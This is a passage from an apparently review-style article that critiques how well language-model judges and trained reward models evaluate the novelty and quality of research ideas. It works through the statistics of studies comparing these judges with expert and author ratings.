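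The treatment of ties also affects how often a judge agrees with experts. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, DeepSeek declared a tie in 30% of the cases. Leaving out ties, as Kargupta and colleagues did, could raise DeepSeek's agreement with Expert 2 from 34% to as much as 53%. But the worst result, Gemini's 22% agreement with Expert 1, would rise to 27% at most, so ties don't explain it.

A test can't reveal a judge's preference for the kind of idea that models produce if researchers wrote every idea, as in RINoBench, or if models wrote both ideas in each pair. Sinhahajari and colleagues compared a model's questions directly with researchers' questions, and theirs is the study in which the judges' preferences were the opposite of the experts'.

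Averaging the human scores makes any judge look better. Suppose that a judge's scores correlate at c with a single rater's, that any two raters correlate at r, and that everyone's scores have a variance of 1. The average of k raters then has a smaller variance, (1 + (k − 1)r) / k, because their individual errors partly cancel. Its covariance with the judge's scores is still c. Dividing by the standard deviation gives

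correlation with the average = c × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r))

In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, for example, three PhD students graded the novelty of 20 machine-written ideas. A GPT-5.6 judge's grades had a correlation of 0.68 with the students' average, while the students' correlation with each other was only 0.42. With k = 3 and r = 0.42, √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)) is 1.28, so a fourth student who agreed with the three as well as they agree with each other would have a correlation of about 0.42 × 1.28 = 0.54 with their average. The judge's 0.68 is still higher, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.68 and 0.42. With only 20 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.86, so the judge may agree with the average no better than a fourth student would.

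The same formula gives a lower figure for Shen and colleagues' result. If each idea had two reviewers whose scores correlated at 0.41, the judge's correlation with their average score, also 0.41, would correspond to about 0.35 with either reviewer alone.

The RINoBench grades were also averages, so averaging can't explain the weak results there. The judge that reached 0.68 on the 20 ideas used the RINoBench grading scale and prompt, yet its correlation with the reviewers' grades on RINoBench was 0.17. A likely reason is that the students and the judge worked from the same short ideas and related papers, while the ICLR reviewers had read complete papers, including the results. Some of what the reviewers rewarded probably isn't in the short version. An automated judge may therefore agree well with people who have the same limited information but poorly with people who know more.

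### Rewarding claims of newness

A judge that reads only a short text may take phrases such as "the first" or "a novel approach" as evidence of novelty, whether or not the idea is new. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, looked for this effect in 99,245 journal articles that British universities had submitted to a national research assessment. ChatGPT models scored the articles from their titles and abstracts on the assessment's scale of one to four stars.

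Kousha and Thelwall compiled 282 three-word phrases that signal a claim of novelty, and found at least one in 17.5% of the abstracts. These abstracts had higher average scores in all four broad subject groups, by 0.08 to 0.11 stars. The difference was largest for originality. In health and life sciences, abstracts with the phrases scored 0.116 higher on originality, 0.023 higher on significance and 0.002 higher on rigour.

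This doesn't show that the phrases raised the scores. Researchers who have done something new are more likely to say so, and a good judge would give their articles higher originality scores anyway. Longer abstracts also have more room for such phrases and may score higher for other reasons.

Kousha and Thelwall tried to separate these explanations by comparing ChatGPT's rankings with expert scores. In 33 of 34 subject areas, ChatGPT ranked articles with the phrases higher, relative to their expert scores, than articles without them. But the assessment's scores for individual articles had been deleted, so each article's expert score was its department's average. An unusually original article from an average department would therefore also rank higher with ChatGPT than its expert score implied, even if ChatGPT had judged it perfectly.

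Rewriting experiments give better evidence of cause because they change the wording while keeping the research the same. Kousha and Thelwall describe one by M. Li and colleagues, who had language models rewrite 120 conference submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five automated reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher and the cautious versions lower, although the effect varied between reviewers. These submissions were finished papers, so a reviewer could at least check the claims against the results, whereas a proposal offers less to check them against.

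Judges may respond to claims of novelty while undervaluing novelty itself. Kousha and Thelwall also describe a study by Machado of 139 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. People were more likely to fund proposals that human reviewers rated as more novel, but GPT-4o was not more likely to choose them in pairwise comparisons. In Sinhahajari and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5's best questions averaged 2.98 out of 3 for addressing a gap, compared with 2.01 for the authors' questions. The experts noted that many of the model's questions imitated the form of a research gap without being original.

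### Missing reused work

Gupta and Pruthi found that disguised reuse like that in the resonance proposal is fairly common. Their 13 experts examined 50 machine-written research documents and judged that 24% paraphrased an existing method or borrowed heavily from one. Automated plagiarism detectors were inadequate at catching this reuse.

An automated judge depends on retrieval for earlier work that it did not learn in training. In the study by Kargupta and colleagues, GPT-5.1 was given only one retrieved paper for each proposal, so it could easily miss reuse spread over several papers. Liu and Zhai found the same weakness in the embedding measure.

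The choice of comparison papers can change whether ideas seem to have improved. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* compared ideas that four models wrote with and without extended reasoning. When the judge compared the ideas with the eight papers supplied to the model, reasoning raised the average novelty grade from 3.16 to 3.37. When the judge searched the web for related work instead, the average did not improve with reasoning, going from 2.29 to 2.21. The web test covered only two topics and used a stricter prompt, so its grades aren't directly comparable with the first set.

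RINoBench largely avoids this problem. Schopf and Färber removed ideas when they couldn't trace the reviewers' arguments to the idea itself or to work cited in the paper. This excluded cases in which a reviewer rejected a claim of novelty by naming work the paper didn't cite, which are the cases where a judge most needs to search well.

Comparing a judge with experts can also hide the failure, because the experts may have missed the same paper, as the resonance proposal's reviewers did. Shen and colleagues took their expert scores from the same set of reviews. To measure whether a judge catches reuse, researchers need ideas whose sources somebody has already traced.

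### Clustering scores near the middle

The models that Schopf and Färber tested gave mostly 3s and 4s. Llama 3.3 70B did hardly better than if it had answered 4 every time. Five of the seven models failed to identify any of the 34 highly novel ideas at the top of the scale.

Their mean absolute errors, between 0.93 and 1.04 grades, seem to show that they were usually close. But the test set has 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas in grades 1 to 5, so a judge that answered 3 every time would have an error of

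(15 × 2 + 60 × 1 + 87 × 0 + 81 × 1 + 34 × 2) / 277 = 0.86

A constant answer has a lower error than any of the seven models, and a slightly lower error than the best GPT-5.6 result, 0.87. It does well on this measure because most ideas score near the middle, but it is useless for choosing between ideas.

The same problem affects comparisons with individual raters. Shen and colleagues report that their judge's scores differed from individual reviewers' scores by an average of 1.70 points, while reviewers' scores differed from each other by 1.73. Suppose reviewers' scores have variance σ² and correlate at r. The difference between two reviewers' scores then has variance 2σ²(1 − r), while the difference between one reviewer's score and a fixed score at the average has variance σ². If r is below 0.5, the fixed score will usually be closer to a reviewer's score than another reviewer's score is.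 Reviewers of research ideas probably correlate below 0.5, so matching their average difference is weak evidence that the judge is good.

GPT-5.6 also ranked ideas poorly on RINoBench, where the best rank correlation for any version was 0.21. Clustered scores would do little harm if the ranking were right, because a funder could pick the highest-scoring ideas. Stretching the scores over the full scale would spread them out but leave the order unchanged.

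The grading scale may contribute to the problem. A score of 3 includes ideas that combine known approaches in new ways or apply them to new contexts, which could describe most research. A score of 1 requires every aspect of the idea to exist already, and a model that looks for differences can nearly always find one.

### Why short creativity tests are easier to score

Automated scoring agrees much better with people on short creativity tests than on research ideas. In a common test, the alternate uses task, people list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as a brick. Organisciak, Acar, Dumas and Berthiaume (2023), in *Beyond Semantic Distance*, trained language models on human ratings of such answers, using about 27,000 answers from nine studies. The best model's scores correlated at up to 0.81 with the human ratings, compared with 0.12 to 0.26 for earlier systems, which measured how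 far an answer's meaning was from the object. The best model's correlation was about twice what Shen and colleagues found for research ideas, even though the model was much weaker than today's.

One reason is that the answer is only a few words long, and a rater can judge it without reading anything else. For example, "use the brick as a doorstop" is a common answer, and "grind it up for paint" is a rarer one. An answer is novel here if it differs from what people usually say, and language models learn what people usually say from ordinary text. The novelty of a research idea, however, can depend on a single obscure paper, perhaps one published after the model's training ended.

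Value is easier to assess too, because most people can picture whether a brick would work as a doorstop, but nobody can be sure an uncertainty measure will work until someone tests it. The answers also range from the obvious to the bizarre, whereas research proposals that reach a reviewer have often been screened already and are more alike.

The test also suits training an automated judge, because thousands of people answer the same question about the same object, and a model can learn from their rated answers how people score a new one. Research ideas rarely come in large sets that answer the same question. Even two proposals on the same topic may require different background knowledge to judge, and each takes an expert much longer to rate than a test answer does.

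Shen and colleagues found a similar contrast when they checked how well a judge scored analogies. For each of three criteria, they made 20 pairs that were meant to be clear cases, each with one analogy from the judge's top quarter and one from its bottom quarter. Leaving out ties, researchers agreed with the judge 89% of the time on which analogy joined more distant fields and 76% of the time on which was more novel. They agreed with the judge only 60% of the time on which analogy had the deeper correspondence between its parts, and with each other slightly less than chance would predict. Judging whether earthquakes correspond to neural signals takes knowledge of both seismology and brain imaging, while seeing that the two fields are far apart does not.

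## Judging whether an idea fits its field and the people who would pursue it

An automated judge can search the published literature for signs that an idea is old. Contextual fit depends more on things that nobody publishes.

In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had researchers and language models plan eight physics projects. One project is to predict the debris that forms when a laser carves anti-reflection structures for millimetre waves. A judge deciding whether a particular group should take this on would want to know whether specialists still disagree about how the debris forms, because settling a dispute is worth more than confirming what everyone believes. The judge would also want to know whether another laboratory has already tried it and given up without reporting it, and whether the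 group has a suitable laser and somebody who knows what it can do. The choice also depends on who would do the work, since a PhD student with a year of funding left can take less risk than a professor with several other projects.

Failures are probably the hardest of these to find out about. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, write that language models are not trained on failed experiments, rejected grants, abandoned notebooks or the unwritten lists of dead ends that circulate in laboratories. (Their paper also appears as *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the source of the 61% agreement rate for conference reviewers mentioned earlier.) They asked 26 models for hypotheses, and every model proposed null hypotheses, which predict no effect or no difference, less often than scientists do. They attribute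 this to the training data, since journals publish few null results. Their prompt may have contributed, because it asked for "publishable" hypotheses.

### Facts and preferences

A group could write much of this information into a judge's prompt, including its equipment, who is free and for how long, the approaches it has abandoned, and its field's main disputes. But two members who read the same complete prompt may still rank two ideas differently because their preferences differ. More text may not settle that disagreement, and neither member has to be wrong. Tolerance for risk depends partly on facts, such as what the group would lose if an experiment failed, and partly on preference, namely how much someone minds failing.

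Interest is also a matter of preference. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2024) had 110 group leaders at the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rate 4,451 machine-written ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5. They treat interest as a first reaction, before considering timing, resources and strategy, so an idea can be interesting but impractical for now. Although the system had tailored each idea to the leader's recent papers, 37% of the ideas got a 1, the most common rating, and only 25% got a 4 or 5. Predicting the ratings was also hard. GPT-4o, which was given details such as the leaders' recent paper titles, had about a 67% chance of ranking a highly rated idea above a lower-rated one, compared with 50% for guessing.

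Public information about a field may not add much either. *IdeaTaste* had models write proposals from the literature up to 2025 and compared them with what four research communities published in 2026. In one version of the test, the models also got a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, with each one's share of recent papers. For Llama 4 Scout, a Meta model from 2025, the list raised the match with the community's later ideas from 4.3% to 4.9% in one area and lowered it in the other three. The communities' own papers matched each other at 11% to 14%. However, the test had models write ideas rather than judge them, and a list of popular topics contains nothing about failures or equipment, so a prompt with private information might do better.

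People are also least willing, or least allowed, to share private information. Liu and colleagues note, for example, that the US National Science Foundation bars reviewers from uploading proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved.

### Asking scientists about ideas close to their own

Bao and colleagues consulted the people who already know the context. They collected 121,640 preprints, 88% of them in biology and medicine, 9% in social science and 3% in chemistry. A language model extracted each paper's background and research puzzle, but not the authors' answer. In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers repay more reliably when a group is jointly liable for its members' loans than when similar people borrow individually. The human hypothesis is that members monitor each other and pressure anyone who might default. The 26 models were given only the background and the puzzle, and proposed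 their own hypotheses.

Each participating author received five of these hypotheses, chosen to differ from one another, and rated each from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and probability of being true. After seeing all five, they rated how likely they would be to study each in a new paper, as a measure of their willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists supplied 25,139 sets of ratings.

Only about 6% of the invited scientists took part. Bao and colleagues found that respondents didn't differ systematically from non-respondents in career length, output, citations or previous use of AI. But they couldn't compare the two groups' attitudes to AI, which could matter because the survey told the scientists that AI had generated the hypotheses.

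### What the authors preferred

Bao and colleagues estimated what made an author more willing to adopt one hypothesis than another. Each extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. They conclude that scientists are averse to risk. That doesn't follow, because even someone indifferent to risk would rather study a hypothesis that is likely to be true, other things being equal. The differences between fields are better evidence of risk aversion. An extra point of probability raised willingness by 0.27 points in social science and 0.33 in biology and medicine. The difference is statistically significant but small, and Bao and colleagues attribute it to the high cost of failed experiments in the life sciences.

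Authors also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. The study measured resemblance by the similarity of the texts' embeddings, where 1 means identical. The paper calls resemblance the strongest single driver of adoption, but its coefficient of 1.28 is the effect of going from no resemblance to complete resemblance. It can't be compared directly with 0.31, which is the effect of one point on a nine-point scale. A rise of 0.1 in resemblance would add about 0.13 points of willingness, about as much as one more point of novelty.

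The 1.28 also leaves out the effect that resemblance has through the other ratings. Going from no resemblance to complete resemblance raised the feasibility rating by 2.29 points and the probability rating by 3.42, and lowered the novelty rating by 3.15. Weighting these by what each rating is worth gives a rough total effect on willingness:

1.28 + (0.13 × 2.29) + (0.31 × 3.42) − (0.12 × 3.15) ≈ 2.3

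The authors' own ratings of quality therefore explain a bit less than half of their preference for familiar ideas.

Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt the hypotheses, although they rated the quality about the same as other scientists did. Overall, willingness was 0.16 points lower among the most cited scientists than among the least cited. The gap was 0.51 points in social science and between 0.06 and 0.12 points in each of the other three fields. The scientists rated only machine-written hypotheses, so the survey can't separate a dislike of AI from a reluctance to take up anybody else's idea. Senior researchers may also have less room for new projects.

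Social scientists also gave the hypotheses the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Bao and colleagues suggest this is because social science is more pluralistic, with competing interpretations, findings that depend on context, and theories that keep changing. A language model tends to reproduce the most common pattern in its training data, and in a field without a consensus there may be no such pattern. An economist and an anthropologist, for instance, might disagree about what would count as an explanation of the loan puzzle.

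This is plausible, but social scientists may also be stricter raters in general. If scientists in each field had also rated some of their colleagues' hypotheses, without knowing who or what wrote each one, the ratings would show whether social scientists are stricter only with machine-written hypotheses or with all hypotheses.

### Whether authors are the best judges

Bao and colleagues chose authors to judge ideas that extend the authors' own work, on the premise that they are the best informed and most motivated to do so. These authors' preference for familiar ideas weakens that premise, but how much depends on the question they are answering.

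The authors may have known more about how probable the hypotheses were. They had usually just tested their own hypothesis, and if the results supported it, a similar hypothesis is more likely to be true. A similar hypothesis is also less novel, as they said.

After accounting for quality, authors' remaining preference for hypotheses like their own could come from attachment to their ideas or from good judgement about which ideas suit their laboratory. A laboratory already has the equipment, data and skills to pursue such hypotheses, and the survey asked authors what they themselves would study, so favouring familiar ideas may be sensible. But this preference would mislead a funder that wants the best idea for the field, and an author with a mistaken theory would tend to favour machine-written hypotheses that share the mistake.

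Other studies give mixed evidence on whether judges favour ideas close to their own work. Gu and Krenn's group leaders were less interested in ideas that involved a collaborator from a more distant field (a correlation of −0.22). Gu and Krenn can't tell whether the leaders disliked interdisciplinary work or just preferred ideas close to their own expertise. But in the medical grant competition that Boudreau and colleagues studied, reviewers were harsher on proposals close to their own research. This is compatible with Bao and colleagues' findings, because Boudreau and colleagues measured closeness to a reviewer's subject, while Bao and colleagues measured closeness to an author's answer. A specialist could easily be strict about their subject and still be lenient towards people who agree with them.

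The survey sent each paper's hypotheses to that paper's author, so it can't show how often two equally informed people would agree. Having a second specialist with no stake in the original hypothesis rate the same five ideas would test this directly.

### How untrained judges did on the same ideas

Bao and colleagues gave the authors' rating instructions to three language models with no special training for the task: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and a research version of OpenAI's o4-mini that searches the web. No model's ratings correlated with the authors' above 0.35 on any criterion. The web-searching model did best, but retrieval added little. Giving each model a persona made up of the author's own hypotheses helped slightly in most cases, but the gain wasn't significant for the web-searching model, whose novelty ratings got worse.

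The persona described what the author believed, but not equipment, failed attempts or tolerance for risk. A full account of a group's circumstances could therefore still be useful, even though the gains from the persona were small. Even a large gain would have been ambiguous, because a judge that knows the author's answer can imitate the author's preference for similar answers.

The three judges mostly gave scores in the upper middle of the scale. Telling them to use extreme scores where appropriate increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. This matters for the next test, which used 5,000 pairs of hypotheses in which an author had rated one higher than the other. The table shows how often each judge picked the hypothesis the author had rated higher.

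| Judge and method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini with web search, scoring singly | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search, comparing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1, scoring singly | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| DeepSeek R1, comparing directly | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, scoring singly | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, comparing directly | 53% | 58% | 60% |

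The test counted a tie as an error, and judges that stay near the middle of the scale often give both hypotheses the same score. The scores below 50% therefore don't mean that the judges preferred the wrong hypotheses. Having the judges compare the two hypotheses directly removed the ties and raised every score. Bao and colleagues put little weight on the improvement, because the verdicts changed a lot when they swapped the order of the hypotheses or reworded the question.

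Established measures of novelty also performed near chance, including counts of new two- and three-word phrases, the distance between embeddings, and perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. Most of these measure how far a hypothesis departs from the wording or meaning of the puzzle. An irrelevant hypothesis can therefore score high, but the authors were rating whether an idea was both new and interesting.

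The paper correctly concludes that automated judges agree only weakly with experts, but experts often agree just as weakly with each other. Hesselberg and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review at four Norwegian funders. A judge that reaches 0.35 with one author might therefore be doing about as well as another specialist would. The comparison is rough, because the funders' reviewers scored whole applications. The three models also date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. A model that Bao and colleagues trained on the authors' ratings did better than those three.

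### Plans from people and machines

The physics study could show whether automated judges favour machine-written ideas, which the survey couldn't because all its hypotheses came from a model. For each of the eight projects, an expert supplied a title, background and goal. A graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic then wrote a one-page plan, as did mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. Four senior researchers and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, scored the 32 plans from 1 to 5 on four aspects without knowing who had written them.

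The human reviewers gave the human and machine plans almost identical average scores, 3.52 and 3.51. Both automated reviewers scored the machine plans nearly a point higher on average than the human ones. The table shows the average score for machine plans minus the average for human plans.

| Aspect | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.08 | +1.13 | +1.21 |
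| Suitability of methods | −0.26 | +0.58 | +0.75 |
| Planning of resources and tools | +0.17 | +1.21 | +1.13 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.07 | +0.58 | +0.67 |
| Overall | −0.01 | +0.88 | +0.94 |

The automated reviewers preferred the machine plans on all eight projects. If they had no preference, that would happen by chance only once in 256. They didn't favour their own company's model, since both automated reviewers gave their highest scores to ChatGPT's plans. Nobody carried out the plans, so the study can't prove that the automated reviewers were wrong. They may have found merits that the human reviewers missed, and the human reviewers often disagreed with one another.

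The human reviewers preferred the human plan on five projects and the machine plans on three. Liu and colleagues report that the machines' lead depended strongly on how good the human plan was, with a correlation of −0.95 between the lead and the human plan's score. Most of that correlation arises because the lead is the machine score minus the human score, so a low human score automatically produces a large lead. Given how widely the scores varied, the correlation would be between about −0.78 and −0.91 even if the human and machine scores were unrelated.

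The reviewers also guessed whether a person or a machine had written each plan, and many of their reasons concerned how well the plan fit its context. Human reviewers suspected a machine when a plan had unrealistic or round-number timelines, or irrelevant tools. They suspected a person when it had a narrow, feasible scope or mentioned a specific instrument that hinted at the author's institute. They correctly identified 79% of the machine plans and 72% of the human ones.

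The automated reviewers cited many of the same signs and identified all 32 authors correctly. They took details such as the energy range of a laser's pulses as evidence of a human author. Yet both gave the human plans lower scores for resource planning than any of the three models' plans. The rubric's wording may be partly responsible. Its top score requires a plan to specify data, software, AI tools and computing needs precisely, and a long list of tools can look precise whether or not the project needs them.

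### Predicting an average expert or a particular one

If people's preferences can legitimately differ, the designer of a judge has to decide whose preferences it should predict. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, tested this on 307 machine-written product ideas based on patents. Experts with at least five years' experience in the relevant industry gave 3,109 scores on six criteria, and they often disagreed. Among the experts on natural language processing, Krippendorff's alpha ranged from −0.23 for customer need to 0.48 for market size. This measure of agreement works like kappa but also accounts for how far apart two scores are.

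Hirota and colleagues argue that the experts agreed better on which ideas were in the top half. They measure overlap by dividing the number of ideas that both experts placed above their median by the number that at least one did. But two people who each picked half of the ideas at random would average about 0.33 on this measure, and one of the reported values is no higher than that. Some of the apparent improvement therefore comes from switching to a measure on which random picks score above zero.

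They then compared an aggregate judge, which was given up to nine examples of scores from other experts, with a personalised judge, which was given the same number from the expert whose scores it had to predict. The examples always came from different patents. The table shows the share of an expert's top half of ideas that the judge also put in its top half. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Criterion | Aggregate judge | Personalised judge |
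|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Customer need | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

Personalised judges did better on four of the six criteria, but the average over all six rose only from 58% to 62%. On innovativeness, the criterion closest to novelty, personalising made the judge clearly worse. Experts agreed comparatively well about innovativeness, so other people's scores may have been just as informative there. That can't be the whole explanation, because the language-processing experts agreed even more about market size, where personalising helped a lot.

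A personalised judge can also improve just by learning how strict an expert is. For example, one idea was to apply a patented way of customising software screens to electronic medical records. The expert and the personalised judge both gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness, while the aggregate judge gave it 4. The two judges described the idea similarly and differed mainly in how strictly they scored it. Matching an expert's strictness brings the scores closer together but doesn't help anyone choose between two ideas. This problem affects the figures in the table less, because they depend on how each expert and each judge ranked the ideas.

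In a small comparison in *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two PhD researchers each rate the same 2,000 machine-written ideas, then trained a separate model on each person's ratings. The first researcher's model predicted which of two ideas that researcher preferred 76.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for the model trained on the second researcher's ratings. For the second researcher's preferences, the figures were 80.0% for their own model and 74.6% for the other. Models trained on ratings from language models scored between 46% and 67%, although they received their input in a different format.

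Most of what could be learned about either researcher's taste was therefore shared with the other, and the personal part added two to five points. That figure may be too high, because Gu and colleagues chose each model's final version using the same test questions they used to report its accuracy. This favours a researcher's own model over the other researcher's. Two raters are also too few to show how much taste varies among researchers in general.

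A funder choosing projects for a whole field would do better to predict the average expert's judgment, since one reviewer's taste shouldn't decide what the field works on. A personalised judge makes more sense for a group leader choosing the group's next project, provided the leader has rated enough ideas for it to learn from. But the judge would probably also learn the leader's preference for familiar ideas, so its top suggestions could be the ones the leader was most likely to think of anyway.

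## Training an automated judge on expert ratings

Hirota and colleagues tested personalised judges that learned an expert's preferences from a few examples in the prompt. With thousands of ratings, researchers can train the model itself, adjusting its weights until its output reproduces the experts' preferences. The result is a reward model, which reads an idea and returns a number instead of a written answer. Bao and colleagues trained one on the ratings from their survey of preprint authors.

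### From ratings to preferences

Raw ratings are awkward training targets because scientists differ in strictness, so Bao and colleagues only compared hypotheses rated by the same scientist. Suppose a scientist gave five hypotheses novelty ratings of 8, 6, 6, 3 and 2. Of the ten possible pairs, they kept only those that were adjacent in the ranking and not tied, which leaves 8 over 6, 6 over 3, and 3 over 2. When they also included pairs whose order follows from the others, such as 8 over 3, the model got about 90% of its training pairs right but under 60% of new ones, a sign that it was memorising.

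They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the method that Chen and colleagues used to rank idea-writing systems. Here the language model computes each idea's strength, or score, from its text, so it can also score ideas that nobody has rated. The difference between two scores gives the probability that a scientist prefers one idea to the other.

The training loss for a pair is −ln(P), where P is the probability that the model gave to the scientist's choice. Suppose the model scores idea A at 1.2 and idea B at 0.4. The difference of 0.8 gives a 69% chance that the scientist prefers A. The loss is 0.37 if the scientist preferred A and 1.17 if the scientist preferred B. Training changes the score difference more than twice as strongly in the second case.

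This loss treats an 8 over a 2 the same as a 6 over a 5. To use the size of the gap, Bao and colleagues subtract a margin from the score difference:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B − λm))))

Here A is the preferred idea, r_A and r_B are the model's scores for the two ideas, m is the gap between the scientist's ratings, and λ sets how much that gap counts. If the scientist rated the ideas 8 and 6 and the model scores A 0.8 higher than B, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the loss from 0.37 to 1.46. The model has the order right, but its lead is too small for a rating gap of 2, and the loss returns to 0.37 only when the lead reaches 2.8. The best λ was 1 for biology and social science, 0.1 for chemistry and 0 for medicine, so the margin didn't help in every field.

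### How accurate the trained judge was

Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, to give separate scores for novelty, feasibility and probability. They tested it on the same 5,000 pairs as the untrained judges and did not use those pairs in training. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the author. Each of the four trained models was tested on its own field, and the other two judges were tested on all fields.

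| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biology ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social science ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on medicine ratings | 67% | 60% | 66% |
| Trained on chemistry ratings | 60% | 48% | 62% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a general reward model | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini with web search, comparing directly | 61% | 59% | 61% |

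General reward models learn to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, but this evidently does little to help them predict which hypotheses scientists prefer. The three that Bao and colleagues tried scored between 47% and 55%. The biology model beat Skywork by an average of 14 points, but it beat o4-mini's direct comparisons by only about 6. Only 3% of the preprints were in chemistry, and a model trained on all four fields did better on chemistry than the chemistry model, reaching 59% on feasibility.

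The trained model's prompt included the author's own hypotheses, which a judge of new ideas might not have. Authors tended to rate hypotheses like their own as more probable and less novel, so the model could get many pairs right just by checking which hypothesis was closer to the author's. Training a version without the authors' hypotheses would show how much this shortcut contributes to the model's accuracy.

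### Why beating 61% is not beating an expert

Bao and colleagues compare their results with the 61% agreement rate between conference reviewers. Their biology and social science models exceed it on every criterion, but the two sets of data are very different. The reviewers scored finished papers, while the authors rated short hypotheses on separate criteria. Different reviewers had also scored the two papers in each pair, so the order could reverse just because one paper's reviewers were stricter. Bao and colleagues call 61% a minimum that any reliable model should exceed. The model's task was harder in one respect, since neighbouring hypotheses in an author's ranking are often hard to separate.

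The comparison would favour the model even if the data were the same. When one reviewer predicts another, both people's quirks cause disagreement. A model trained on thousands of people can learn their shared preferences, so only the quirks of the person it is predicting cause disagreement. By the earlier formula for two equally good raters, a judge that always followed the shared preference would match these reviewers on about 73% of pairs, whether that preference was good judgement or a common prejudice. A better benchmark would be how well a second specialist, who had also read the author's hypotheses, predicts the same ratings.

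### Learning from citations

Expert ratings are expensive, so other teams use records that scientific communities produce anyway. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million preprints, they built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations. Their judge, SciJudge, reads the titles and abstracts of both papers, reasons in writing, and predicts which has more citations.

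SciJudge was trained by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question several times, each right answer receives a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Unlike a Bradley–Terry reward model, SciJudge does not score ideas individually, so ranking many ideas takes many comparisons.

The table gives results for the version with 30 billion parameters. A pair counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders.

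| What decides the better paper | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 70% | 83% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 72% | 83% |
| Reviewers' scores at ICLR | 77% | 89% |
| Online attention | 78% | 86% |

Training also improved SciJudge by 8 to 12 points when both papers in a pair were linked to the same professor or had closely matched topics. SciJudge must therefore have learned more than which research groups and topics are popular.

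However, GPT-5.4 scored 82% on the papers up to 2024 without any special training, so the training mostly brought a smaller model up to the level of a stronger one. Some of those papers may have been in GPT-5.4's training data. The scoring rule also inflates some of the gains, because a model that always picks the first paper scores zero. The smallest model went from 5% to 62%, probably in large part because it learned to ignore the order of the papers.

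SciJudge's 83% doesn't show that it judges ideas better than the model Bao and colleagues trained, because SciJudge had an easier task. Citation counts combine the decisions of many researchers, the paired papers had clear gaps in citations, and the abstracts often included results. There is some evidence that SciJudge also works on proposals, since its verdicts on impact matched researchers' about three-quarters of the time in the study by Kargupta and colleagues.

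### Learning from what journals publish

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained models to predict which of four journal tiers an article was published in. They object to using citations instead because citations take years to accumulate and depend partly on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. They argue that individual reviewers disagree a great deal, but a field's publication record combines thousands of decisions, so a model can learn standards from it that no single reviewer applies consistently.

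The models read short pitches containing an article's research question and theoretical framing but not its methods or results, so the task is closer to judging an idea than SciJudge's is. All the test articles appeared after June 2025. The team also recruited people to judge the same pitches in management research. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Who judged the 120 management pitches | Correct tier |
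|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59% |
| 48 journal editors and board members, by majority vote | 42% |
| 174 junior researchers, by majority vote | 41% |
| The same editors and board members, individually | 36% |
| 11 untrained models, on average | 31% |

The best model here was Qwen3-4B, a small model trained on only 4,479 examples. (The majority votes exclude pitches with tied votes.) In the other seven fields, the best trained models were right on between 55% and 86% of pitches. The models' confidence also predicted their accuracy, while the experts' confidence did not. On the tenth of pitches about which the models were most confident, they averaged 95% accuracy.

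This is the best evidence so far that a model can learn taste from data, because the model and the experts were given the same text and task. But the task was to recognise what leading journals publish, which depends on fashion and subject matter as well as quality. The model had also been trained on thousands of labelled pitches. Gong and colleagues reply that if superficial cues revealed the tier, untrained models would do better. That reply is weak, because an untrained model may detect the cues without having learned which tier they indicate.

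The four-tier format also exaggerated the advantage of training. When the models picked the better of two pitches, GPT-4.1 was right 76% of the time before training and 84% after. Much of the trained models' lead on the four-tier task therefore probably comes from learning where the boundaries between tiers lie. Some models also relied on details of the text. When Gong and colleagues shortened the pitches, the trained GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 55% to 49%, but that of its smaller version, GPT-4.1-nano, fell from 58% to 33%.

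### Inheriting the raters' preferences

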